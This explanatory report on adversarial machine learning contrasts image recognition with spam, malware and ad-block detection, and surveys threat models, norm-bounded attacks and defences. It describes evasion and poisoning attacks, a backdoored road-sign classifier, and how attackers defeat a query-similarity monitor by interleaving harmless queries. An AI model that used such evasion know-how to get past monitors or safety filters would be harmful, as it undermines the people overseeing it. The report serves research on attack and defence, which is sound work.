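# Adversarial learning problems with and without an inherent attacker: image recognition versus spam and malware detection

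## What separates the two kinds of problem

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems fail, and of how to build systems that withstand such attempts. Much of the research concerns image recognition and the detection of spam and malware (software written to do harm). These tasks differ in whether they would still exist without attackers. If every attacker disappeared, people with large photo libraries would still want to sort their pictures of cats and dogs, but spam filters and malware detectors would have nothing to find. Programs would still crash and lose data by accident, but looking for those faults is debugging rather than malware detection.

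In this report, tasks that pass this test are called recognition tasks, and those that fail it are called detection tasks. Finding objects such as pedestrians in an image, known as "object detection", counts as recognition because the objects are there whether or not anybody wants to hide them. The distinction seems to have no standard name and no single originator. Vorobeychik's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* uses "detection problems" for security tasks, chiefly spam, malware and intrusion detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) separates computer vision from cyber security and says that computer vision has "no real adversary", with a few exceptions. That division is close to the one used here but not identical, since some tasks on images exist only because of attackers.

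### Vocabulary common to both

Both kinds of task usually rely on a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A developer trains it on examples with correct labels (training data), then measures its performance on examples not used in training (test data). *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) accurately lists both object recognition and spam filtering as classic examples of this procedure, called supervised learning.

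The classifier reads a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a record of which words occur in an email. The feature space is the set of all possible lists, and the problem space is the set of real pictures, emails and programs. Almost any list of pixel values is a valid picture, so the difference between the two spaces hardly matters for images. It matters a great deal for programs, because changing one arbitrary byte can make a program do something else or crash, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out.

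A detection task typically has two classes, and the positive class is conventionally the bad one. In spam filtering, a false positive is a legitimate message that lands in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam message that reaches the inbox.

An evasion attack changes a classifier's inputs while it is in use, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with its training data beforehand. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, gives examples of evasion from real spam, such as "v.ia.g.ra", which people read easily but a filter looking for the whole word misses. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, reprint an example of poisoning in which an attacker has planted a hidden rule in a road-sign classifier, so that it labels a doctored stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Spam filters that keep learning from incoming mail can also be poisoned. A spammer might send junk full of ordinary business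 vocabulary so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* names spam, worm, intrusion and fraud detection as areas where an adversary can exploit a learning system's flexibility in this way.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this broad definition but observes that much recent work assumes a narrower one, a small change to an input that the model had classified correctly. Researchers describe the size of the change with the ℓp norms, a family of measures. Suppose an attacker changes only two pixels, brightening one by 3 units and the other by 4. The ℓ0 norm is the number of changed pixels, 2. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm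 is the largest single change, 4. A test usually sets a maximum size, the perturbation budget ε. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical limit for images of 8 steps per pixel on a scale of 255. For an email, the ℓ0 norm would count the words that the spammer added or removed. There is no such ready measure for the action space, the wider set of inputs that an attacker is able and willing to submit.

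Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, much as a spammer can open an account with an email provider and send it trial messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a spam filter to get past it. Each trial is risky because the attacker may lose the account if the defender's system flags the input as bad. Biggio and Roli add that even black-box attackers always have some prior knowledge. For instance, someone attacking a malware detector has to know whether it analyzes programs as they run, because adding code that never executes won't affect a detector that does.

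One common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on inputs altered to raise its error, so that it learns to resist such changes. Testing whether any defence works requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence.

### What fixes the true label

Researchers call the standard that determines an input's true label the oracle. For a photograph, the oracle is human perception, so a picture shows a cat if people see a cat in it. If an attacker repaints the picture until people see a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. According to Rando and colleagues, image researchers adopted norms because swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack. These researchers use a small distance from the original, measured by a norm, as a proxy for "still looks the same".

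Spam has a different oracle. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes data on spam, defines it as unsolicited bulk email, and in its FAQ, it summarises the principle as "it's not about content, it's about consent". Fawcett prefers a narrower definition, unsolicited commercial email from a person unacquainted with the recipient. Under either definition, the words of a message do not determine whether it is spam. The same advertisement is spam to one person and welcome to another who signed up for it, and a spammer can rewrite every sentence of a message and it is still spam. A program is malware because of what it does when it runs. The payload limits what these attackers can change. It is what the input must still deliver to be worth sending, such as an advertisement or working malicious code.

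People still label spam for testing. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) describes an exercise in which the organisers fed messages to each filter in chronological order and compared its output with a gold standard set by human adjudicators. But the adjudicators were estimating a fact about a sender and a recipient, so they could be wrong in a way that a group of people looking at a picture of a cat hardly could.

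### Who makes the bad inputs

In a recognition task no class is bad, and most people who take pictures don't care how a classifier labels their photographs. Tests of robustness add an attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences against small image changes and found that nearly all of them give the attacker a randomly drawn example to start from. Spammers and malware authors write their own material, so they have no such starting point. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the case of an advertisement inside an image attachment, where the spammer creates the whole image and there is no original for it to resemble.

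Only the malicious class changes its inputs to evade detection. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) defines the problem so that the adversary can modify malicious inputs but not innocent ones. Vorobeychik explains that benign inputs "certainly wish to remain benign". Senders of ordinary mail, for example, have nothing to gain from looking like spammers.

One result is an unusual kind of drift (change over time in a deployed model's inputs). Fawcett tracked words through an archive of spam from 2002 and found that "nigeria" and "lagos" surged in week 18 with a money-transfer scam, while "christmas" surged late in the year. Photographs drift too, as cameras and fashions change, but spam also drifts because spammers study the filters and respond to them. Dalvi and colleagues argue that learning methods built for changing data do not solve this problem, because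 they allow for data that change over time but not for data that change because of the classifier.

### What accuracy on untouched data is worth

A classifier that correctly names 95 out of 100 holiday photographs should do roughly as well on the next hundred, so its accuracy is meaningful even if no one tests it against an attack. For malware, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) argues that the effective accuracy is the accuracy under attack, which the researchers expect to be at or near zero without proper defences. They accept slightly lower accuracy on unmodified files in exchange for resistance to attack.

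Not every malware author adapts. Gilmer and colleagues note that a statistical detector might target known malware families used by unsophisticated attackers, or help analysts by routing files to the right expert. In those roles, accuracy on last month's files still gives some indication of accuracy on this month's, though it is closer to a best case than to an expected result. Dalvi and colleagues warn that performance in these domains can fall rapidly after deployment, as the adversary learns to defeat the classifier.

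Even when spammers don't adapt, plain accuracy is a misleading measure of a spam filter. Fawcett cites one user whose daily mail ranged from 32% to 90% spam within a month. On a day with 90% spam, a filter that discards every message is 90% accurate but loses all the real mail. Research datasets varied about as widely, from 16.6% to 88.2% spam, so a filter that outperforms others on one dataset may well do worse than them on another.

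### Which errors the attacker wants

A spammer profits from only one kind of error, the false negative. Attacks on image classifiers can aim for a wider range of errors. Biggio and Roli distinguish error-generic attacks, which aim for any wrong class, from error-specific attacks, which aim for a particular one. In their experiments on a humanoid robot's vision system, an error-specific attack aimed to have a bottle of laundry detergent classified as a cup.

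Other researchers call these attacks untargeted and targeted, which causes some confusion when there are only two classes. Gilmer and colleagues describe the spammer's attack as untargeted, while Fleshman and colleagues describe the malware author's as targeted. In both cases a bad input is classified as good, and the terms overlap because, with two classes, any error on a bad input is the error the attacker wants.

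The defender's errors also differ in severity. Fawcett writes that missing a spam message is a slight irritation, while losing a legitimate message can be critical. He reports that one developer counted the words of legitimate mail twice for this reason, and that another team's filter labeled a message spam only if the probability was above 0.999. These precautions help spammers by letting more spam through, and the need to protect legitimate mail limits how far a defender can respond by blocking more. Fleshman and colleagues observe that image classification lacks this asymmetry, since mistaking a cat for a dog is generally about as bad as mistaking a dog for a cat.

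The asymmetry holds for evasion attacks but not for some poisoning attacks. Biggio and Roli include attacks on availability, in which the attacker tries to disrupt a system for its legitimate users. For example, an attacker who wants a company to switch off its spam filter would benefit from false positives.

### Two literatures

Research on spam and research on images began about a decade apart. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filtering as a contest between a classifier and an adversary. Lowd and Meek followed soon after. The filters they studied were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. A few changes, starting with the words of greatest weight, got a spam message past the filter and left it readable.

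For a while some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli recount that they and their colleagues then fooled nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input moves the classifier's output fastest. The earlier attack had mostly failed because it was suited to linear models. Biggio and Roli's group also fooled classifiers of handwritten digits, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

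Szegedy and colleagues arrived at a very similar method in 2013 and 2014 while investigating a different question, namely what deep networks (neural networks with many layers) had learned about images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes were almost invisible, and a great many papers followed.

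Biggio and Roli complain that those papers treat 2014 as the start of the field and rediscovered much that security researchers already knew. One of their examples is the surrogate model, a substitute that the attacker trains and practises on. They have a stake in this, since the newcomers overlooked their work too. But Gilmer and colleagues agree that the work on defending against small changes developed mostly without close connections to the older research, and their co-author Ian Goodfellow wrote some of the early papers on deep networks. The separation therefore looks well established. It is more doubtful that everything in the newer work was rediscovery, because nothing in the spam literature had led anyone to expect changes that people cannot see.

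The separate origins of the two lines of research led to different methods. Szegedy and colleagues were testing how sensitive a network is, and a minimal change suits that purpose. An attacker has no reason to keep changes small, so Biggio and Roli prefer to test security with attacks that make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. The early security work measured changes with the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or ℓ2, while work on images uses ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Vorobeychik attributes these choices largely to convention and finds no principled analysis of threats behind them.

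Rosenberg and colleagues ask why images attracted most of the attention when the attackers were elsewhere. They answer that image recognition is a popular topic anyway, and that a complete attack on a malware detector is harder to carry out because the altered program still has to work.

### Another sense of "well defined"

A recognition task has an objective even without an attacker, and one could call it well defined for that reason. Rando and colleagues, who write about attacks on language models, instead call an early problem well defined if the attacker's goal, the rules and the measure of success were all clear. They include both fooling an image classifier and getting a spam message past a filter in 2004. Including spam is reasonable because the message either got through or did not. A task can therefore have a clear score and still exist only because of attackers. Fawcett's evidence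 suggests that the score was clearer for the attack than for the filtering service, since the harm done by losing a message varies from one user to the next and the researcher who designs the test may not know it.

### Borderline cases

Face recognition can be used with or without an inherent attacker. Matching names to faces in a photo album involves no attacker, but a checkpoint exists because somebody might try to get in. Gilmer and colleagues describe two versions of the checkpoint. In one, the system holds a list of banned people, and a group of them wants to get any one member inside. They can wear any disguise that leaves the face mostly uncovered and does not alarm the guards, and they need the system to miss a match. In the other, the system admits only the people on its list, so the attacker has to impersonate one of them and needs a false match. Both versions could use the same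 software to compare faces, but which error counts as a successful attack depends on what the list is for. The oracle is also a problem here, because the true label is the person's identity, and a good enough prosthetic fools the human guard as well as the camera.

Content moderation resembles image recognition in some of the four respects and spam and malware detection in others. If a platform bans nudity, human perception settles whether a picture contains any, as in a recognition task. Some people will post such pictures without trying to evade anything, so a moderation system would be needed even without attackers. Other people do try to get past it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll", who wants to get any objectionable material onto the service, and a harasser, who posts compromising pictures of a particular person. The harasser has less freedom because the victim must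 remain recognisable. Both can make large and obvious changes to an image, and both want only false negatives, where the system lets a banned image through. For most practical purposes, moderation behaves like a detection task that includes a recognition task.

Deepfakes are synthetic images, video or audio that imitate real people, and Rosenberg and colleagues list them among the exceptions to their remark that computer vision has no real adversary. Deepfake detection belongs mostly with spam and malware detection, even though its inputs are often pictures. Whether a video is a deepfake depends on how it was made, and a perfect one looks genuine to everybody, so human perception cannot be the oracle. Without deceivers, film studios and satirists would still make synthetic video, but they would have little reason to hide that it was synthetic, so they could label it and no detector would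 be needed.

Some tasks attract manipulation but would exist without it. Dalvi and colleagues list web search as an adversarial domain, alongside spam and fraud. A search engine would still have to rank pages if every webmaster were honest, so by the test above search is not a detection task. College admissions, which Vorobeychik discusses as strategic classification, are similar. Applicants pay for test preparation to improve their scores, but a college would have to choose among applicants even if none did.

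Whether a task has an inherent attacker depends on how people use the model, and the same model can serve both kinds of task. For example, a photo library might use a classifier to tag pictures of firearms, and a marketplace might use the same classifier, unchanged, to block advertisements for guns. In the library, the classifier does image recognition, and the owner can use its accuracy on ordinary photographs to estimate how well it will work. On the marketplace, sellers begin to compose their pictures to get past the filter. The old test score is no longer a reliable estimate there, because the people who took the test photographs had no reason to avoid the firearm label.

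## What an attacker may do in each kind of problem

An attack that works in a laboratory may still be of no use to anyone. To judge whether it matters, one can ask who would carry it out, what they would gain, and whether they have an easier way to gain it. Answering these questions requires knowledge of the system and the people around it, but no experiment. Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who claim to improve security to describe at least one real system where their assumptions about the attacker hold. They then looked for such systems themselves and sorted them by action space, meaning what the attacker may do.

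### Five action spaces

The action spaces differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting point (the input they alter) and in what requirements the altered input must meet.

| Action space | Starting point | What the finished input must satisfy | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Random draw from ordinary data | People cannot tell it from the original | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
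| Content-preserving change | Random draw from ordinary data | It still clearly shows the same thing, such as the same person | Pirated sports broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks or sounds like a real input | Voice command hidden in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries the payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Stolen phone with face unlock |

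In the broadcast scenario, a pirate streams a boxing match to people who haven't paid, while an automated system looks for copies of the original broadcast. The pirate has to show that particular match, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or footage of a television screen, and pirates already use these tricks. The viewers also want the stream to evade detection, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes from them.

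The voice command is a weaker example, as Gilmer and colleagues admit. An attacker plays a television advertisement that makes a home device unlock a door or buy something. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is in the room and the device doesn't announce what it is about to do. Otherwise, the attacker could play any noise that works. Similarly, if there are no guards at the face-recognition checkpoint described earlier, a disguise no longer has to look like a real face.

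A phone thief can hold anything up to the camera. The thief may have to build a mask first, but Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits separately because those limits depend on the application and the attacker's tools.

Spam and malware are the standard cases of content-constrained input, because the attacker only has to preserve the payload. Most image recognition tasks have no attacker, so researchers who want to test robustness have to invent one.

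### Why the starting point matters

An attacker who is given a random photograph has to find an error close to it, while one who can choose the photograph can start wherever the model is already weak and may not need to alter anything. In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and hopes that the model gets one wrong. If a model errs on 5% of ordinary inputs, this takes about twenty tries on average. People have posted pictures of a granola bar and a traffic cone that fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog.

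Many defences against small changes to an image make a model slightly less accurate on unmodified images. Such a defence helps an attacker who can choose the input, because the model misclassifies more unmodified images that the attacker could use.

The same distinction exists within spam. A spammer who wants to get any advertisement through can discard a draft that the filter catches and write another, while one who has to deliver a particular message has fewer options. Gilmer and colleagues credit earlier work on spam detection with making this distinction.

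Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed about how much the error rate on ordinary data should matter. He argued that for security the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, the inputs that a one-step gradient attack can produce are a vanishingly small part of all possible inputs, yet they cause an error almost every time on most undefended models. A model could therefore have a very low test error and still be easy to attack. Neither view justifies assuming a random starting point, because an attacker with a reliable method can still apply it to whichever input suits them.

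### The usual rules in image research

Papers on defending image classifiers mostly follow one set of rules. The attacker receives a random test image *x* with true label *y* and looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and ε is the perturbation budget. The researcher then reports how often the model errs on the altered images. Gilmer and colleagues inferred these rules from well over fifty papers, many of which never state them.

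The rules come closest to the indistinguishable change in the table, but they don't fit it well. If an attacker shifts a picture sideways by one pixel, few people will notice, but most pixel values change and the distance is large in every ℓp norm. Two altered images can also be the same ℓ2 distance from the original even though one looks nearly identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. A larger ε allows more of the invisible changes but also more of the obvious ones.

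Gilmer and colleagues discuss two papers on defending malware detectors in which the attacker starts from a randomly drawn malicious file and may change only a few of the features that the detector reads. They find it implausible that a malware author would accept either limit. Malware authors alter code, and they think about the detector's features only when that helps them. Some already write viruses that encrypt their payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to the ℓ0 limit in an earlier spam study, which capped the number of changed features, because the limit had a realistic justification there.

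### The stop sign

The most common justification for studying small changes is a hypothetical attack on a stop sign. An attacker alters the sign so subtly that people see nothing wrong, but a self-driving car fails to recognise it and drives into the intersection. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs already get knocked over, by accident or otherwise, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs whether or not anybody attacks their classifier.

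This is a strong argument against the scenario as researchers usually describe it, but it doesn't cover every attacker. A fallen sign also endangers human drivers, and somebody will probably put it back up. A person who wants to harm only one company's cars, and to keep doing so for weeks, has a reason to leave the sign legible. But a sign can have stickers and scratches on it and still be legible, and in the best-known experiment on stop signs the alterations were, as Gilmer and colleagues put it, "far from subtle". This attacker needs a content-preserving change, which doesn't have to be small, so a defence against tiny pixel changes would not stop them.

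In two other popular scenarios, the attack fails because a person eventually looks at the input. In the first, a driver prints a subtly altered licence plate to avoid traffic fines. Drivers can contest fines in court, so a misread plate mostly guarantees that a human will review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the picture, or convincing mud, works better because a human can't read the plate either. In the second, a forger alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the transaction, perhaps sooner than with an ordinary forgery.

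After going through such cases, Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had found no compelling example of a real system where the attacker's change must be indistinguishable. They did not claim that stealth is worthless, since it may give an attacker deniability or more time before anybody notices. They argued that an attacker who finds no invisible change that works can use a visible one or start from a different input. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field from the same year, makes the same point in the heading "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

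### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The disagreement about rules is partly a disagreement about definitions. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a keynote talk at a workshop on deep learning and security, compared two. Both begin with a seed *x*, the input that the attacker wants to disguise, and both require the classifier *f* to give the disguised version *x′* the class *t* that the attacker wants. They differ in the second condition:

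- **Distance:** f(x′) = t and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where Δ is a simple measure such as an ℓp norm.
- **Oracle:** f(x′) = t and B(x′) = B(x), where B is the behaviour that matters, such as what a program does when it runs.

Under the oracle definition, *x′* can look nothing like *x*. A malicious file that its author has completely rewritten still counts if it does the same harm and the detector lets it through. The distance definition needs no oracle because it assumes that a small change never alters the true class. Evans objected that every model that divides inputs into classes has adversarial examples under the distance definition, because some inputs always lie near a boundary. He also objected that the limit on the attacker is unnatural, and that the definition treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable, although an attacker surely does not. When he sorted the papers at the workshop,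 six used the distance definition and three used the oracle definition.

The definition a researcher chooses affects which attacks they try. Under the distance definition, the natural method is to follow the gradient until the change reaches the maximum allowed distance. The oracle definition sets no such limit, so the researcher changes the input in any way available, runs the result to check whether it still behaves as before, and keeps the promising versions. Evans and his colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files this way.

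The choice also affects defences. If every attack is a small change, a defender can try to remove small changes. Evans and his colleagues did this with "feature squeezing". One version reduces the number of brightness levels in an image, so pixels that differed slightly become identical. The defender runs the model on the original and the squeezed image, and treats a large difference between the two outputs as a sign of tampering. On handwritten digits, the method detected 98.2% of adversarial images with false alarms below 4%. On the more varied photographs of ImageNet, it detected 85% with false alarms below 5%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the detector, but Evans also tested some who did.

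Squeezing offers little protection against an attacker who can rewrite the whole input, because the changes are no longer small. No simple operation can undo every change that leaves the behaviour alone. A defender who accepts the oracle definition has to look for features that attackers can't easily alter without losing the payload. Gilmer and colleagues make the related point that an imperfect malware detector may still be useful if the features it uses are hard to change.

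Evans's oracle definition fits detection tasks well, except that it still starts from a seed. That is realistic for a malware author who has a working program, but a spammer writing a new advertisement has no earlier version whose behaviour the new one must match. Read strictly, the oracle definition therefore does not cover this spammer, though the content-constrained row of the table does.

### Small budgets as a necessary condition

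Researchers who study small changes can reply to critics that anybody who can make large changes can also make small ones. A model that fails when a few pixels change invisibly will also fail against a freer attacker, so resistance to small changes is necessary for security but not sufficient. This reasoning holds even if no attacker needs to keep changes small. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which names Gilmer and colleagues among the critics, argues that norm-bounded attackers are worth studying, partly because robustness is necessary for a model to be conceptually sound. That argument concerns whether the model has learned the right thing, and it would hold even if there were no attackers.

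Goodfellow made a similar argument in 2018. According to Gilmer and colleagues, he and his co-authors on an early paper had intended the ℓp problem as a toy problem that was easy to score and whose solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions essentially optimised the score directly and did not seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digits that other researchers had failed to break within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. When they let the attacker alter the background freely as long as the digit stayed readable, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the defence, after a median of 6 queries.

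That experiment is compatible with the claim that small-change robustness is necessary. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) is a stronger challenge to the claim because it questions whether robustness within a given budget is desirable. A norm ball (all inputs within distance ε of an image) may contain pictures that people would label differently. A model that gives one answer throughout the ball is then wrong about those pictures, and an attacker can use them. The paper reports that even models trained to resist small changes, below 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, were more vulnerable to this kind of attack than undefended models. The necessity argument therefore holds only for budgets small enough that no true label changes, and the norm alone does not determine how small that is.

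The argument is also of limited use for detection tasks. Suppose a spammer has fifty ways past a filter and a defender closes one. The defender has met a necessary condition for perfect security, but the spammer can still get through almost as easily. It makes more sense to start with the methods spammers already use. Gilmer and colleagues praise an older spam filter for this reason. It was built to resist deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using at the time, although it could still be fooled in other ways.

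### Ad blocking

Ad blocking offers the best candidate for a real attacker who wants invisible changes. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) cite Gilmer and colleagues and call ad blocking a perfect example of the threat model that Gilmer's group had thought unrealistic. Ad blocking counts as a detection task, since blockers exist because publishers show ads to people who would prefer not to see them.

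Ordinary ad blockers recognise advertisements by web addresses and page code, so publishers change the code to evade them. Facebook, for example, scrambled the code behind its "Sponsored" label without changing how the label looked. "Perceptual" ad blockers are meant to avoid this problem by identifying advertisements from how the page looks to a person. Adblock Plus added image matching and worked on Sentinel, a neural network that finds advertisements in screenshots.

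Several features of the setting favour small changes. The ad blocker runs in the user's browser, so a publisher can download and study it offline with white-box access. The publisher has a particular page to show and the advertiser has a particular campaign to run, so neither can keep trying new advertisements until one gets through. Both also want the page to look as they designed it, and rules on deceptive advertising require the advertisement to remain recognisable as an advertisement. The random starting point and the demand for stealth, which looked artificial for stop signs, therefore have commercial reasons here.

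Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers. Three look for the AdChoices logo, a small mark that many advertising networks put on their ads. Three examine individual frames within a page, and one examines a screenshot of the whole page. Sentinel had not been released, so the researchers built an imitation and trained it on news sites instead of Facebook. To keep the test fair, the team members who built the team's own two detectors were not the ones who attacked them. The test material came from ten leading news sites.

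Changes of at most 2 to 4 steps per pixel on the 255-step scale were enough to hide the advertisements from the frame classifiers every time. The whole-page detector was harder to fool, because a publisher does not control the advertisements on its page and an advertising network controls only the advertisements. The researchers solved this with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many inputs. They computed a mask from 200 screenshots, made it 99% transparent and laid it over the entire page. The detector had originally found 24 of the 30 advertisements in 20 other screenshots, but it found none once the mask was added. An advertising network that altered only its own advertisements on the BBC's site succeeded 95% of the time according to the paper's table of results, and 100% according to its text.

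An attack on a simple logo matcher supports both sides of the argument about norms. The matcher, average hashing, ignores small pixel changes by design, so attacks limited to a small ℓp distance don't work on it. Researchers defeated it by adding up to three transparent rows and columns to the logo, which are invisible once the logo is on the advertisement. The attacker wanted an invisible change, as Tramèr and colleagues say, and a norm poorly described which changes are invisible, as Gilmer and colleagues say.

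Attackers can also exploit false positives in ad blocking, unlike in most spam filtering. A publisher can learn that a visitor is using a blocker by planting a harmless element that the blocker mistakes for an advertisement and checking whether it disappears. A footer of this kind triggered the blocker's ad detector on 19 of 20 pages. In another attack, one Facebook user posts an altered image that makes the blocker hide a different user's post.

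This shows that one class of attacker, with money at stake, would strongly prefer indistinguishable changes. It is less clear that they need them, so this does not clearly refute the claim that no real attacker does. Tramèr and colleagues report that Facebook planted fake advertising labels in ordinary posts to break the site for people with ad blockers, which suggests that at least one company would tolerate some disruption. Visitors also never see the unaltered advertisement to compare it with, so a slightly grainy picture might work just as well, as long as it doesn't annoy them. The paper demonstrates what publishers could do to visual blockers, but the evasion it documents in actual use is the scrambling of page code.

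Later papers propose further candidates. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who alters harmless pictures and spreads them online so that an AI service's safety filter rejects any request containing one. The paper requires the changes to be imperceptible so that people keep sharing the pictures. Here too the victims have no original to compare them with, so a picture that merely looks normal would probably also circulate. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) at least asked people what they could see. Six American election-security experts examined physical examples and chose the noise levels by majority vote. They accepted 16 steps per pixel as imperceptible, twice the typical limit for digital images.

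### The steps before the attack

The criticism so far concerns what the attacker submits. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the attacker became able to submit it. The paper argues that research on evasion starts in the middle of an attack, after someone has already obtained the model or unlimited access to it, and that this makes attacks look easier and defences look worse than they are.

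The main example Eykholt and colleagues discuss is a 2023 paper about a hospital that uses a model to spot staff who open patient records without good reason. The attacker is a nurse or doctor with white-box access to the model, who hides one improper request among others that look innocent. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get hold of the security department's model. Somebody in the IT department could, but that person could also bypass the model. The attacker also needs to know much of the access log. With partial knowledge, the success rate for the improper request fell only from 77% to 70%, but the rate for the requests meant to cover it fell from 100% to 25%. Even partial knowledge meant knowing 30% of a week's log, or nearly 25,000 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. That comparison is rough, since one patient may generate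 many requests and colleagues talk, but a large gap would remain even after a substantial correction.

They also measured how easy it is to detect an attacker's preparation. They attacked small-image classifiers a hundred times with each of two standard methods. Against an adversarially trained model, the white-box method needed about 21 queries on average and the black-box method about 72, and successive queries were nearly identical. A monitor that stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one closely matched any of them stopped the white-box attacker in 93 of 100 trials and the black-box attacker in 87. It raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. Attackers could evade it by sending harmless queries in between. With 35 rounds of these, the white-box attacker succeeded 25 times in 100, and with more rounds it almost always succeeded.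 This required many extra queries, and the attacker had to guess how many queries the monitor stored.

How far this helps a defender depends on where the model runs. An email provider can monitor what each account sends and close suspicious ones. But the publisher who attacks an ad blocker works on a private copy, where no one can monitor the attack. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also use ordinary-looking queries to train a surrogate model, but do not explore this. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to systems like the hospital's, which run where users can't see them and give users no output.

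Security researchers have good reason to assume a strong attacker, because secrets leak, and a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance then fails. Eykholt and colleagues object that reviewers demand resistance to every attacker from defences while asking little of attacks, though they do not dispute that such resistance would be ideal. They count 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at two leading security conferences in 2023. The count gives their objection some support, but it would look the same if defences simply failed more often. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) stated that the field still had no systematic framework for deciding whether an attack is realistic. It pointed out that ordinary JPEG compression can erase a subtle change to an image before the image reaches the model.

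### Where reasoning about motives runs out

This kind of argument is most reliable when it shows that a goal doesn't require the means that researchers assumed. One easier route is enough. For example, we know that a stop sign can fall over without having data on what vandals do. Failing to find examples is weaker evidence that none exist. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches and do not claim to understand all the relevant facts about the systems involved. The ad-blocking paper, which appeared the same year, came from people who were familiar with a system that Gilmer and colleagues hadn't considered.

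Judgements about how difficult an attack is also go out of date. In 2018 it was reasonable to think that a subtle attack took a lot of expertise. Eykholt and colleagues used a free library that generates an adversarial image with a single command. This removes much of the skill needed for a digital attack, so there is less reason to expect attackers to prefer something cruder, although altered road signs are no easier to print and install.

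Above all, developers cannot determine by reasoning alone how often attackers appear. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison between an undefended image classifier and one with a defence that somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The defended model is the better choice only if attackers using the assumed method are present at least 7.1% of the time. A developer can calculate that threshold in advance, but has to monitor the deployed system to learn whether attackers are present that often.

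## Mathematical models of attacker and defender

The 7.1% threshold takes the attacker's behaviour as given. Other models derive that behaviour from what the attacker wants and the penalty they assign to each change to an input. Researchers built one well-known model of this kind for image recognition and an older one for spam. The two models differ in who the attacker is and when the attacker stops.

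### The worst case within a budget

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make a model's average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker who may alter every example first. Vorobeychik gives a version of the problem for a finite training set:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), where each maximum runs over all δ with c(δ) ≤ ε.

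Here xᵢ is the i-th training example and yᵢ is its true label. The model f has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. As before, δ is the attacker's change, ε is the budget and L is the loss, while c(δ) is the cost of the change. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem under the usual rules in image research, with a general cost in place of the norm. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that minimize the sum of these worst-case losses. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm as the cost and called better measures of visual similarity an important direction for research.

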